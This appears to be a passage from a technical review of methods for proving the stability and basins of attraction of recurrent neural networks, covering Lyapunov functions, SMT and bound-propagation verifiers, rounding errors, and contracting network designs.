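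They also shorten the simulations. Instead of following a trajectory until it converges, they follow it briefly and use the network's own value at the last state for the remainder. For a map, this corresponds to the identity

$$V(x) = 1 - e^{-S_k(x)}\big(1 - V(f^k(x))\big),$$

which is the Zubov equation applied over $k$ steps. They report that even a simulation of 0.01 seconds helps.

The second stage searches for states where the decrease condition fails and retrains on them, with penalties that keep the level sets roughly in place. Both stages were needed on the cart and pole and on a planar quadrotor. No run produced a working result with random sampling in place of guided sampling, or with the second stage alone. After the first stage alone, simulated trajectories from the region converged in every run, but a search still found violations.

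| System | State dimension | Best earlier volume | Their volume | Growth in width per dimension | Evidence for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 2.5 times | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 4.3 times | Proof |
| Vertical-takeoff aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 2.7 times | Search found no violation |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 7.3 times | Search found no violation |
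| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Not applicable | Simulated trajectories converged |

The volumes are averages over runs, and the growth in width is the $n$-th root of the volume ratio, where $n$ is the state dimension. A 150,000-fold increase in volume is about a sevenfold increase in each direction. Part of the gain comes from a better controller, which enlarges the true basin. A fixed recurrent network's basin can't be enlarged, so the table overstates what the sampling method alone would achieve there. However, guided sampling and the growing box need no controller, and they address the problem that random sampling would have with a large hidden state.

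The evidence weakens as the dimension grows. In the twelve-dimensional case, longer searches often found violations of the decrease condition that the second stage had missed, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. The region may well lie in the basin, but the learned $V_\theta$ is not a Lyapunov function on the whole region.

### Requiring decrease only over several steps

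A function that fails to decrease at some steps can still prove convergence. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require a decrease only on average over several steps. They study controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which also produces a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from each state. This estimate is a natural starting point for a Lyapunov function, and they add a neural network to correct it. They used the corrected function to certify controllers on standard simulated control tasks. When they trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, their condition certified larger regions than the usual one-step condition did.

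A simple version of the condition, with equal weights, requires that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m V(f^i(x)) < V(x)$$

for every state in the region other than the attractor. To see why this is enough, define

$$U(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{m-j}{m}\,V(f^j(x)).$$

Moving one step along the trajectory changes $U$ by the average of the next $m$ values of $V$, minus $V(x)$. This difference is negative, so $U$ is an ordinary Lyapunov function.

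For the two-by-two Jacobian from earlier, plain squared distance fails the one-step condition because it rises in the first step from $(0,1)$. Averaging it over the next ten steps gives a function that satisfies the condition in every direction, but averaging over nine steps is not enough.

If $V$ is the squared distance, $U$ approaches the infinite sum $W$ as $m$ grows, so the condition over several steps is a finite version of the construction behind the Zubov equation. This condition allows a simpler $V$, but the proof has to cover $m$ successive applications of the network. The certified region must also be a sublevel set of $U$, because a trajectory can temporarily leave a sublevel set of $V$.

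### Where a trained function can still fail

Even a very accurate network has trouble in two places. The exact solution drops in one step by

$$V(x) - V(f(x)) = \big(1 - V(x)\big)\big(e^{\|x - x^*\|^2} - 1\big).$$

The first factor vanishes at the boundary of the basin and the second at the attractor, so a small error in $V_\theta$ near either one can turn a decrease into an increase. For example, if $V_\theta$ for $\tanh(2x)$ were within 0.005 of $V$ at every positive state, it would be guaranteed to decrease only where $V$ drops by more than 0.01. This guarantee excludes positive states below about 0.008 and those within about 0.1 of the attractor.

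The ellipsoid from the linearization closes the inner gap, since the remainder bound already certifies a radius of 0.54. Serry and colleagues require a small sublevel set of $V_\theta$ to lie inside such an ellipsoid, so they need $V_\theta$ to decrease only between that level and a larger one. A closer fit can narrow the gap at the boundary but not close it.

Training does not guarantee an error of 0.005 either, because the loss is an average over samples. A mean squared residual of $10^{-5}$ over 90,000 states allows a residual of 0.95 at one of them, and it does not limit the residual at states that were not sampled. Liu and colleagues leave open whether training can be guaranteed to find the solution. The certificate therefore depends on a separate check that covers every state in the region.

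## Checking a learned Lyapunov function over every state

Several kinds of program can check that a trained $V$ decreases at every state in a region, including unsampled ones. All of them have trouble near the fixed point, where the decrease shrinks to zero.

### What samples leave open

In twelve dimensions, a regular grid of a million test states has only about three points along each axis. If a million states are instead sampled independently at random and none shows a violation, then with 95% confidence violations fill less than about three millionths of the sampled volume.

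Even a tiny set of states where $V$ fails to decrease can determine where trajectories end. Suppose a fixed point attracts every state farther away than $10^{-4}$ and repels every state closer than that. Then $V$ fails to decrease only in a tiny ball, but trajectories stay near the fixed point without converging to it. A second attracting fixed point also violates the decrease condition, because $V(f(x)) = V(x)$ there. If its basin is narrow, random samples will probably miss it.

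Checking that $V$ decreases at sampled states proves that it decreases at every state only if there is a bound on how much $V(x) - V(f(x))$ can vary between samples. Most of a verifier's work is computing such bounds.

### The condition to prove

The decrease has to hold on a sublevel set, whose shape is known only through $V$, while most verifiers work on boxes. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore state the condition over a box $B$ around the fixed point. For every $x$ in $B$, they require

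$$V(x) \ge c \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,f(x) \in B \ \text{ and }\ V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)\,\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. $V$ must also be zero at the fixed point and positive elsewhere in $B$, which the network's design can guarantee. By the Lyapunov theorem, the states in $B$ with $V(x) < c$ then form a certified region. The factor $1-\kappa$ adds a rate, because after $t$ steps the value is at most $(1-\kappa)^t c$.

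The alternative $V(x) \ge c$ exempts the rest of the box from the decrease condition. For the neuron $x^+ = \tanh(2x)$, take $V = (x - 0.9575)^2$, the box $B = [-1, 2]$ and $c = 0.9$. At $x = -0.5$, $V$ rises from 2.12 to 2.96, which is allowed because 2.12 is above 0.9. Requiring $V$ to decrease on all of $B$ would fail, even though the states from about 0.009 to 1.906 form a certified region.

### Searching for a violating state

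An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about real numbers has a solution. To check a certificate, one asks the solver for a counterexample, which is a state $x$ in $B$ with $V(x) < c$ for which $f(x)$ leaves $B$ or $V(f(x))$ exceeds $(1-\kappa)V(x)$. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possible answers in *LLM2Cert*.

| Answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| unsat | No violating state exists, so the condition holds |
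| sat | The state that the solver returns violates the condition |
| δ-sat | A weakened version of the query has a solution, so the condition may or may not hold |
| Timeout | Nothing |

The solvers Z3, cvc5 and Yices give exact results for some kinds of arithmetic. For $\tanh$ networks, researchers mostly use dReal, which accepts functions such as $\tanh$ and sine if every variable has a finite range. dReal uses a numerical tolerance $\delta$ and returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat".

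When dReal returns "unsat", the original query has no solution, so the condition holds exactly. When it returns "δ-sat", the reported violation may be a state where $V$ does decrease, but by less than the tolerance $\delta$. Barring bugs, a certificate that passes is therefore as reliable as one checked by an exact solver, but some valid certificates will not pass.

Some of those failures are unavoidable. For the neuron, the decrease in $V$ at a small distance $z$ from the fixed point is about $0.97z^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$, dReal can report a violation at any state within about 0.03 of the fixed point, even though $V$ decreases at every such state except the fixed point.

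Counterexample-guided training adds each violating state to the training set, retrains $V$, and has the solver check the new $V$. This repeats until the solver finds no violation or time runs out. If the recurrent network is already trained, only $V$ changes. Without a time limit, the loop might never end, and Li and colleagues warn that the method usually needs a carefully designed starting point and can produce a function that is hard to verify.

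### Bounding whole boxes of states

Bound propagation computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a function over a box, one operation at a time. Its simplest form, interval bounds, passes a range of values through each operation.

For the same neuron, with $V = (x - 0.9575)^2$, the next state from any $x$ in the box $[0.4, 0.6]$ lies between $\tanh(0.8) = 0.664$ and $\tanh(1.2) = 0.834$, so $V(f(x))$ is at most 0.086. $V(x)$ is at least 0.128, its value at 0.6. $V$ therefore falls by at least 0.04 in one step from every state in the box.

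On the larger box $[0.1, 0.6]$, $V(x)$ is at least 0.128, but the next state can be as low as 0.197, so $V(f(x))$ may be as large as 0.578. These bounds prove neither a decrease nor a violation, because they compare the smallest $V(x)$, which occurs at 0.6, with the largest $V(f(x))$, which occurs at 0.1. Branch and bound splits the box in half and checks each half, splitting again wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

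| Box | Smallest $V(x)$ | Largest $V(f(x))$ | Guaranteed decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.128 | 0.578 | None, split |
| 0.35 to 0.6 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | 0.369 | 0.578 | None, split |
| 0.225 to 0.35 | 0.369 | 0.287 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 to 0.225 | 0.537 | 0.578 | None, split |
| 0.1625 to 0.225 | 0.537 | 0.414 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 to 0.1625 | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.054 |

Seven bound computations prove that $V$ decreases on the whole box.

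Linear bounds avoid much of this splitting because they keep track of how each quantity depends on $x$. On $[0.1, 0.6]$, three straight lines are enough:

1. $V(x) \ge 0.794 - 1.215x$, because a convex curve lies above its tangent, here the one at 0.35.
2. $\tanh(2x) \ge 0.070 + 1.273x$, because $\tanh$ is concave for positive inputs and lies above the chord between the ends of the box.
3. $-(y - 0.9575)^2 \ge -0.752 + 0.884y$ for every next state $y$ between 0.197 and 0.834, again by a chord.

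Substituting the second line into the third and adding the first gives

$$V(x) - V(f(x)) \ge 0.104 - 0.090x,$$

which is at least about 0.05 on the box. One pass proves the decrease without any splitting.

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates this for large networks. It works backward from the output to the input, bounding each nonlinear operation with a line above and a line below. This takes a similar amount of computation to a gradient. For a ReLU neuron whose input may be negative or positive, any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the verifier can adjust these slopes to tighten the result. It can also split into cases by whether a neuron is on or off, instead of splitting the box.

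Li and colleagues describe how the program first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting states. If it finds none, it tries one pass of linear bounds, and if that is inconclusive it starts branch and bound. It can choose which side of a box to halve by multiplying each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and picking the largest product. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out, the program returns "unknown".

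Because the bounds are differentiable, training can also optimize them directly, a method called certified training. The loss penalizes every box on which the verifier can't yet prove the condition, and training splits the difficult boxes further. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, this made the model five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training. The tutorial gives no table of network sizes and times.

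Bound propagation can also prove convergence without a learned $V$. Passing the box $[0.1, 0.6]$ through the neuron three times gives $[0.197, 0.834]$, then $[0.375, 0.932]$, then $[0.635, 0.954]$. The last box lies inside the interval from 0.42 to 1.50 that the linearization certifies, so every state in the original box converges. In larger networks the boxes tend to grow looser with each step, which limits this method.

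If a box maps into itself, no trajectory that starts there ever leaves it. For the neuron, $[0.5, 1.2]$ maps into $[0.76, 0.99]$. The check works near the fixed point because the image stays a clear distance inside the box, but it proves only that trajectories remain in the box. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, apply this check to systems whose neural controller is already fixed. An invariant set is rarely a box, so they train an invertible network to find coordinates in which it is one, then use α,β-CROWN to prove the invariance. They found invariant sets for all 45 test systems, while an adapted earlier method found none.

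### The hole at the fixed point

Repeated splitting cannot verify the decrease condition on a box that contains the fixed point. $V(x) - V(f(x))$ is zero at the fixed point, so no valid lower bound over the box can be positive. After each split, one of the halves still contains the fixed point.

The boxes can come arbitrarily close to the fixed point. For the neuron, interval bounds verify a box from $l$ to $u$ below the fixed point exactly when $\tanh(2l) > u$. Starting from 0.6, the first three boxes can end just below 0.834, 0.931 and 0.953. Each box covers at most about five sixths of the remaining distance, so no finite number of boxes reaches the fixed point.

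Allowing a small tolerance makes the check pass but weakens the result. A condition such as $V(f(x)) - V(x) < 10^{-6}$ would let $V$ rise by almost that much at every step. One of the code examples from Li and colleagues is stronger and requires

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) + 0.1\,V(x) < 10^{-6}.$$

A trajectory that stays in the box then ends up with $V$ at most $10^{-5}$. For the neuron, this puts the state within about 0.003 of the fixed point but doesn't prove that the state converges to it.

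The quadratic certificate from the linearization covers the hole, since it certifies the neuron's states from 0.42 to 1.50. In the rest of the region $V < 0.9$, six well-chosen boxes cover the states from 0.009 to 0.42, and a single box covers those from 1.50 to 1.906.

With a learned $V$, branch and bound likewise only has to cover the shell between the level $c$ and a small sublevel set inside the certified ellipsoid, as in Serry and colleagues' work. On this shell, $V$ decreases by at least a fixed positive amount at each step, so every trajectory reaches the small set in finitely many steps and then converges.

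Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, define $V$ as the squared difference between a network's output at $x$ and at the fixed point, plus a quadratic term. They choose the quadratic term so that, near the fixed point, $V$ agrees with a multiple of the quadratic function from the linearization. $V$ then decreases throughout a ball whose radius follows from the network's weights and the derivatives of $f$, so dReal needs to search only outside the ball.

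The experiments covered two continuous-time systems with two state variables, using 512 $\tanh$ neurons and a training grid of 50 by 50 states. dReal checked a small square around each accepted grid point, with many checks running in parallel. When it found a violation, the procedure dropped that point and every point with a higher value of $V$, without retraining. The observed violations lay on the border of the region. The experiments set the ball's radius to $10^{-4}$, but the paper does not report the radius that its bound gives for the trained networks.

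Other tools exclude a neighborhood of the fixed point. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the excluded radius as about $10^{-4}$ for Fossil, a tool by Edwards and colleagues, about $10^{-2}$ for *LyZNet*, and about 0.1 in rescaled units for the two-stage method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. The paper's own verifier, also called Hyperlyve, excludes a box of half-width $10^{-6}$. But *LyZNet* pairs its network with a quadratic function, and where that function covers the excluded neighborhood, the result is stronger than one that leaves a box of $10^{-6}$ uncovered. Without a cover, the certificate proves only that trajectories come very close to the fixed point. Covering Hyperlyve's box should take little computation, since the linearization will usually certify a radius far larger than $10^{-6}$.

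### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

If $V$ is a ReLU network, it is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. Hyperlyve lists all of these regions and checks each one separately. To find them, it starts in one region and crosses each face into the neighboring one, recording which neurons are on. It does this layer by layer, and many processor cores can work in parallel because the regions inside one parent region don't depend on those inside another.

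Checking that $V$ is positive then only requires evaluating it at the corners of the regions, because $V$ takes its smallest value on each region at a corner. The fixed point must therefore be a corner, and Hyperlyve ensures this by setting the first layer's biases to zero. To check that $V$ decreases in continuous time, Hyperlyve needs bounds only for $f$, because the gradient of $V$ is constant on each region.

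Yarbrough and colleagues compared this with two verifiers that treat the whole domain at once, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. The table shows how long each took to check a valid $V$, with a limit of one hour.

| System | State dimension | Neurons in $V$ | Regions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 37 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
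| Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | Timeout | Timeout | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 256 | 21.8 s | Timeout | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | Timeout | Timeout | About 3 s |

Hyperlyve ran on 64 processor cores, while α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor. Including training $V$, Hyperlyve took 77 seconds for the ten-dimensional epidemic model and 53 minutes for the robot arm. The functions are small, with at most 48 neurons, and the number of regions depends more on the network than on the dimension. In a separate test, Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons in about 16 minutes.

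Hyperlyve also helps counterexample-guided training, because it returns one violating state from every region that fails. In an early round on the Lorenz system, all three programs found a first violation in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had collected 221 after twelve seconds. Late in training, the few remaining violations are hard to find. For a robot-arm function with a single faulty region, Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck found nothing within an hour.

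The claim that Hyperlyve certifies larger volumes than its rivals needs a correction. Hyperlyve proves that $V$ decreases throughout a chosen domain, but this doesn't keep trajectories inside the domain. One test system is the earlier example without a polynomial Lyapunov function, $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$, on the square $[-10, 10]^2$. The trajectory from $(10, 10)$ leaves the square immediately, and $x$ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. This trajectory does converge, but the certificate doesn't prove that it will. The problem doesn't arise for the epidemic model, because infection levels can't leave the range from 0 to 1. In general, though, the certified region is a sublevel set of $V$ inside the domain, as it is for *LyZNet*.

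Yarbrough and colleagues treat only continuous time. For a recurrent network with ReLU activations, listing regions could do even better, by proving that $V$ decreases from every state in the box except the fixed point, with no neighborhood of the fixed point left to check separately. If $V$ is also a ReLU network, then $D(x) = V(x) - V(f(x))$ is linear plus a constant on each region of the combined network. Suppose that $D$ is zero at the fixed point and positive at every other corner of every region in the box. Any state in the box other than the fixed point is a weighted average of corners of its region, with some weight on a corner where $D$ is positive, so $D$ is positive at that state too. The combined network has more regions to list, because it contains $f$ once and $V$ twice.

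### Mixed-integer checking in discrete time

Another exact way to handle ReLU neurons is to give each one a binary variable for on or off and pass the problem to an optimizer. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use this method for discrete-time systems, which are closer to recurrent networks. They divide the state space into cells and, on each cell, replace the physical part of the dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds from α,β-CROWN. The optimizer then computes an upper limit on the change in $V$ over the cell, and a negative limit proves that $V$ decreases there.

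A trajectory could still jump out of the verified box, so they take a larger box that contains every possible next state and compute the smallest value of $V$ in the ring between the two boxes. If a state in the inner box has $V$ below that value, its trajectory stays in the inner box, because $V$ would have to rise for it to land in the ring. They enlarge the certified region by verifying one more ring at a time, without retraining.

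The test systems, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each have two state variables. The Lyapunov functions have between 321 and 342 parameters, and the controllers have 177. Several designs make $V$ positive by construction, which leaves only its decrease to verify.

| Function | Pendulum: mean area | Pendulum: total time | Path tracking: mean area | Path tracking: total time |
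|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured network with quadratic upper and lower bounds | 821 | 259 s | 24 | 156 s |
| Plain ReLU network | 194 | 243 s | 16 | 135 s |
| Quadratic function | 324 | 159 s | 56 | 73 s |

The areas are those of the enlarged regions, and the times include training. The structured network certified the largest area on the pendulum, but the plain quadratic function certified more than twice the structured network's area on path tracking and was faster on both systems. A neural $V$ therefore isn't always worth the extra effort in two dimensions. Each run also trained its own controller, so the areas reflect differences in the true basins as well as in the certificates. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighborhood of the fixed point and note that this can give only practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up near the fixed point but may not converge to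 it.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

LLM2Cert replaces the trained network with a formula written by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model receives the system's equations and proposes a Lyapunov function, or another certificate suited to the task. LLM2Cert turns each premise of the relevant theorem into a separate statement to prove and quickly tests these statements on sampled states. An SMT solver then has 30 seconds to settle each one. Statements the solvers can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

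The language model also writes the Lean proofs. When a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, for up to six rounds within 15 minutes. It can't change the statement it has to prove, so it can't succeed by weakening the claim. If a statement remains unproved, the model proposes a new certificate, up to five in total.

Cao and colleagues use both solvers and Lean, and one example shows why. For a two-dimensional system that must stay away from a forbidden disc, the model proposed the certificate $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Solvers proved three of the four statements. The fourth contained a cosine and had unbounded variables. dReal did not apply because it requires bounds, and cvc5 ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

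Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, 25 of them with at least five state variables. It solved 81 using both SMT solvers and Lean, 57 using only SMT solvers, and 60 using only Lean. Lean mattered most for systems with non-polynomial terms. Of the 81 certificates, 40 involved such terms. SMT solvers alone could verify 18 of those 40, and Lean alone could verify 34.

One of the tasks is to find an invariant set for a 10-dimensional Hopfield network, a recurrent network whose attractors store memories. Trajectories never leave this set, and it must contain no forbidden state. Staying in such a set is a weaker property than convergence. It is unclear how far the method extends to trained networks. The equations in the benchmark are short enough for a person to read, but a trained network with 100 neurons has about 10,000 weights with no pattern that a proof could use.

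### Rounding errors in the proof and in the network

Nearly all of these methods compute in floating point, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Rounding errors can undermine a certificate in the solver that finds it, in the verifier that checks it and in the network when it runs.

Convex solvers return matrices that satisfy their conditions only approximately. One can repair an ellipsoid by rounding the matrices to fractions and checking the matrix inequality exactly. The fixed point of a $\tanh$ network is generally not a fraction, so the entries that depend on it need interval bounds. One must also show that a true fixed point lies near the computed one. It is enough to find a small box around the computed point that the network maps into itself, because any continuous map from a box into itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

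Suppose a sum-of-squares certificate has a Gram matrix $Q$ with $M$ rows, and each coefficient is off by at most $\tau$. Moving these errors into $Q$ changes its eigenvalues by at most $M\tau$. The polynomial is therefore an exact sum of squares if the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ is at least $M\tau$. With 351 rows and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, this threshold is about 0.00035. The matrix that Detailleur and his co-authors published has a negative eigenvalue, so it fails this test as printed.

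Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools on the 51 benchmark problems that at least one of the tools supports. The tools certified 19 by their own rules, but only 11 of those passed a strict recheck that allowed no excluded neighborhood and no tolerance. Four of the eight failures were inconclusive "δ-sat" answers, and the other four came from a sum-of-squares method. A failed recheck means that the proof is incomplete, but the system may still be stable.

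Rounding errors can also invalidate bound propagation. A guaranteed decrease of 0.04 is safe from errors of about $10^{-7}$, but near the fixed point the margins become as small as the errors. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A simpler precaution is to require a margin well above the accumulated error. The shape of $V$ also affects the margin. At a distance of $10^{-6}$ from the fixed point, a quadratic function decreases by roughly $10^{-12}$ per step, while a piecewise-linear one decreases by roughly $10^{-6}$. The larger decrease probably helps Hyperlyve work with such a small hole.

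Proof assistants remove most of these doubts about the proof. La Bella and colleagues used one for a few scalar inequalities. Cao and colleagues point to more extensive work, including a machine-checked stability proof for a pendulum controller, exact checking of sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions, and Lean definitions of neural networks with checked bounds on their outputs. These proofs apply to the running system only to the extent that the formal model matches it.

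The trained network doesn't compute $f$ exactly. Its weights are not the problem, since every floating-point number is an exact fraction, but each sum and each $\tanh$ introduces a rounding error. Suppose that the computed next state is always within $\eta$ of $f(x)$. For the neuron with $V = (x - 0.9575)^2$, the condition $V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$ gives

$$|x^+ - 0.9575| \le \sqrt{1-\kappa}\;|x - 0.9575| + \eta.$$

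The distance therefore shrinks until it is about $2\eta/\kappa$. With $\eta = 10^{-7}$, typical of single precision, and $\kappa = 0.01$, which holds throughout the region $V < 0.9$, the state ends up within about 0.00002 of the fixed point. The factor $\kappa$ also keeps the region invariant, because a state near its edge lands far enough inside that rounding can't push it out. A certificate that shows only $V(f(x)) < V(x)$, with no stated margin, doesn't rule this out. In a larger network each neuron adds up many terms, so $\eta$ is larger and $\kappa$ has to grow with it to give the same accuracy.

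A trajectory may never reach $x^*$ exactly. A computer can represent only finitely many hidden states, so every trajectory of a network with constant input eventually repeats. It may stop at a state next to $x^*$ or cycle through several such states.

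## Training a network so that its basin is known by construction

The methods so far start with a trained network and then search for a stability proof. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) instead builds the proof into the network during training. Finding a Lyapunov function for given dynamics is usually hard, but changing the dynamics to satisfy a given Lyapunov function is easy. The method trains both together, so every network it can produce comes with a stability proof. However, it can't certify an existing network, and the built-in guarantee limits the dynamics a new one can represent.

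### Removing the motion that raises V

Manek and Kolter work with differential equations. One network, $\hat f$, proposes a velocity at each state, and a second network supplies $V$. A projection layer then corrects the proposal wherever $V$ would not fall at a rate of at least $\alpha V$:

$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\max\big(0,\ \nabla V(x)^\top \hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

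Take $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, and suppose that $\hat f$ gives the velocity $(2, 3)$ at the state $(1, 0)$. $V$ would then rise at rate 4, but it has to fall at a rate of at least $\alpha V = 1$. The layer changes the velocity to $(-0.5, 3)$, which makes $V$ fall at exactly rate 1 and leaves the component along the level set of $V$ unchanged.

Because the formula divides by the gradient of $V$, that gradient must be nonzero everywhere except the origin. Manek and Kolter ensure this by building $V$ from an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input, plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the origin. An optional invertible transformation of the input allows nonconvex level sets. They prove that every trajectory converges to the origin exponentially fast for any weights, trained or not. In a simulation of a damped pendulum with eight links, their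 model's error shrank toward the end of 1,000 steps, while an unconstrained network's error kept growing.

A recurrent network updates its state in discrete steps, so it needs a different correction. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) multiplies the proposed next state $y$ by $\beta V(x)/V(y)$ whenever $V(y)$ exceeds $\beta V(x)$, where $x$ is the current state and $\beta$ is a constant below 1. If $V$ is convex, this brings $V$ down to at most $\beta V(x)$, because $V(\gamma y) \le \gamma V(y)$ for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) finds the factor by bisection at each state, so $V$ need not be convex. A suitable factor always exists, since a factor of zero sends the state to the origin, where $V$ is zero.

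Without correction, the neuron $\tanh(2x)$ would move the state from 0.5 to 0.762, raising $V = x^2$ from 0.25 to 0.58. With $\beta = 0.9$, the convex formula gives 0.295 as the next state instead, and bisection gives 0.474. Either correction makes every trajectory converge to 0, which removes the neuron's two attractors at ±0.9575.

### Contraction

A network is contracting if any two trajectories that receive the same inputs approach each other at a fixed rate. In symbols, there must be a positive definite matrix $P$ and a number $\rho < 1$ such that, for all states $x$ and $y$ and every input $u$,

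$$\|F(x,u) - F(y,u)\|_P \le \rho\,\|x - y\|_P, \qquad \|z\|_P = \sqrt{z^\top P z}.$$

Under constant input, a contracting network has exactly one fixed point, whose basin is the whole state space. The fixed point may move when the input changes. The single neuron $\tanh(wx + v)$ contracts if $|w| < 1$. With $w = 0.9$, the difference between two starting states falls below 1% of its original size within 44 steps.

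Detailleur and his co-authors analyzed recurrent equilibrium networks after training, but the class also has a version that contracts by construction, introduced in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). The condition for contraction is that a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite. Any matrix of the form $X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ with $\varepsilon > 0$ is positive definite, so training can adjust $X$ freely and compute the weights from the blocks of the resulting matrix. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that ordinary gradient descent then needs no constraints. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) gives sharp conditions of this kind, with an explicit parameterization, for Hopfield networks and standard firing-rate networks.

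The restriction does not prevent a network from modeling a system that is itself contracting. According to *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), recurrent equilibrium networks can approximate every contracting system whose response to its input is Lipschitz, meaning that the response changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. Sometimes the network is meant to forget its initial state. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses a contracting network to estimate a system's state from observations, because the estimate should not depend on an arbitrary initial guess.

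### Gated networks that are stable by design

Many recurrent networks use gates, factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to admit. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyze a gated design in which each layer follows

$$h^+ = f \circ \tanh(h) + i \circ \tanh(Wu + b).$$

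Here $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and both gates, $f$ and $i$, depend on the input $u$ and the hidden state $h$. Each term is at most 1 in absolute value, so a state that starts in the box $[-2, 2]^n$ never leaves it. They prove that every such layer is input-to-state stable, whatever its weights. Specifically,

$$\|h_k\| \le s^k\|h_0\| + \frac{\|W\|\max\|u\| + \|b\|}{1 - s},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute entry for vectors, with the matching norm for matrices, and $s < 1$ is an upper bound on the forget gate $f$.

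This is weaker than it sounds, because the bound includes the bias $b$. If $u$ and $b$ are both zero, the state must converge to zero. If $b$ is not zero, the network can still have several attractors. For example, take one neuron with no input, $b = 3$, a forget gate of $\sigma(-10)$, which is almost zero, and an input gate of $\sigma(10h - 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The update is then very nearly

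$$h^+ = \frac{0.995}{1 + e^{5 - 10h}},$$

which has attracting fixed points at about 0.007 and 0.988. The neuron can store one bit, even though the theorem applies to it. The theorem's bound on its state is about 66,000, while the box already limits the state to 2.

De Carli and colleagues also study the stronger property that trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other, which amounts to contraction. They can prove it only when the weights satisfy an additional inequality, which all the Chaos-Free Networks they trained violated. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, so those networks may still contract. To guarantee contraction, they use the Decoupled-Gate Network, whose gates depend only on the layer's input. It satisfies the inequality for all weights, so it always contracts and can't store the bit.

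The simplification reduced accuracy only slightly on two simulated industrial processes, as measured by "fit", where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than predicting the average. On a pH-control benchmark with seven hidden units, the Decoupled-Gate Network reached 95.6%, the Chaos-Free Network 96.1%, and an LSTM trained with a stability penalty 96.5%, each on a single test sequence. On a system of four water tanks, the two new designs averaged 92.6% and 94.0% over 45 ways of splitting the data. Neither task requires the network to remember a choice for a long time, so these scores don't show how much contraction reduces accuracy on tasks that do.

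### What one attractor rules out

A network with a single attractor forgets its past under constant input, so a contracting network can't hold a decision or a memory indefinitely. Choosing $\rho$ close to 1 only makes the memory fade more slowly.

Global convergence also prevents a network from imitating a system that diverges from some states. For example, in the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, the basin of the origin is the interval from −1 to 1. At $x = 1.5$ the true velocity is 1.875, which points away from the origin, but a globally stable model must move toward it.

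Harting and colleagues show that the error begins at the basin's boundary. Suppose that the proposed velocity $\hat f$ is accurate and that the boundary is a level set of $V$. True trajectories on the boundary stay on it, so $\nabla V^\top \hat f$ is about zero there. The projection still forces $V$ to fall at rate $\alpha V$, which changes the velocity by about

$$\frac{\alpha V}{\|\nabla V\|}.$$

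In the example with $V = x^2$, the true velocity at $x = 1$ is zero and the model's is $-\alpha/2$. Choosing a different $V$ can't remove the problem when the boundary is a closed loop, as it is for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. $V$ returns to its starting value after one trip around the loop, so it can't decrease the whole way, and the projection must change the velocity somewhere on the loop.

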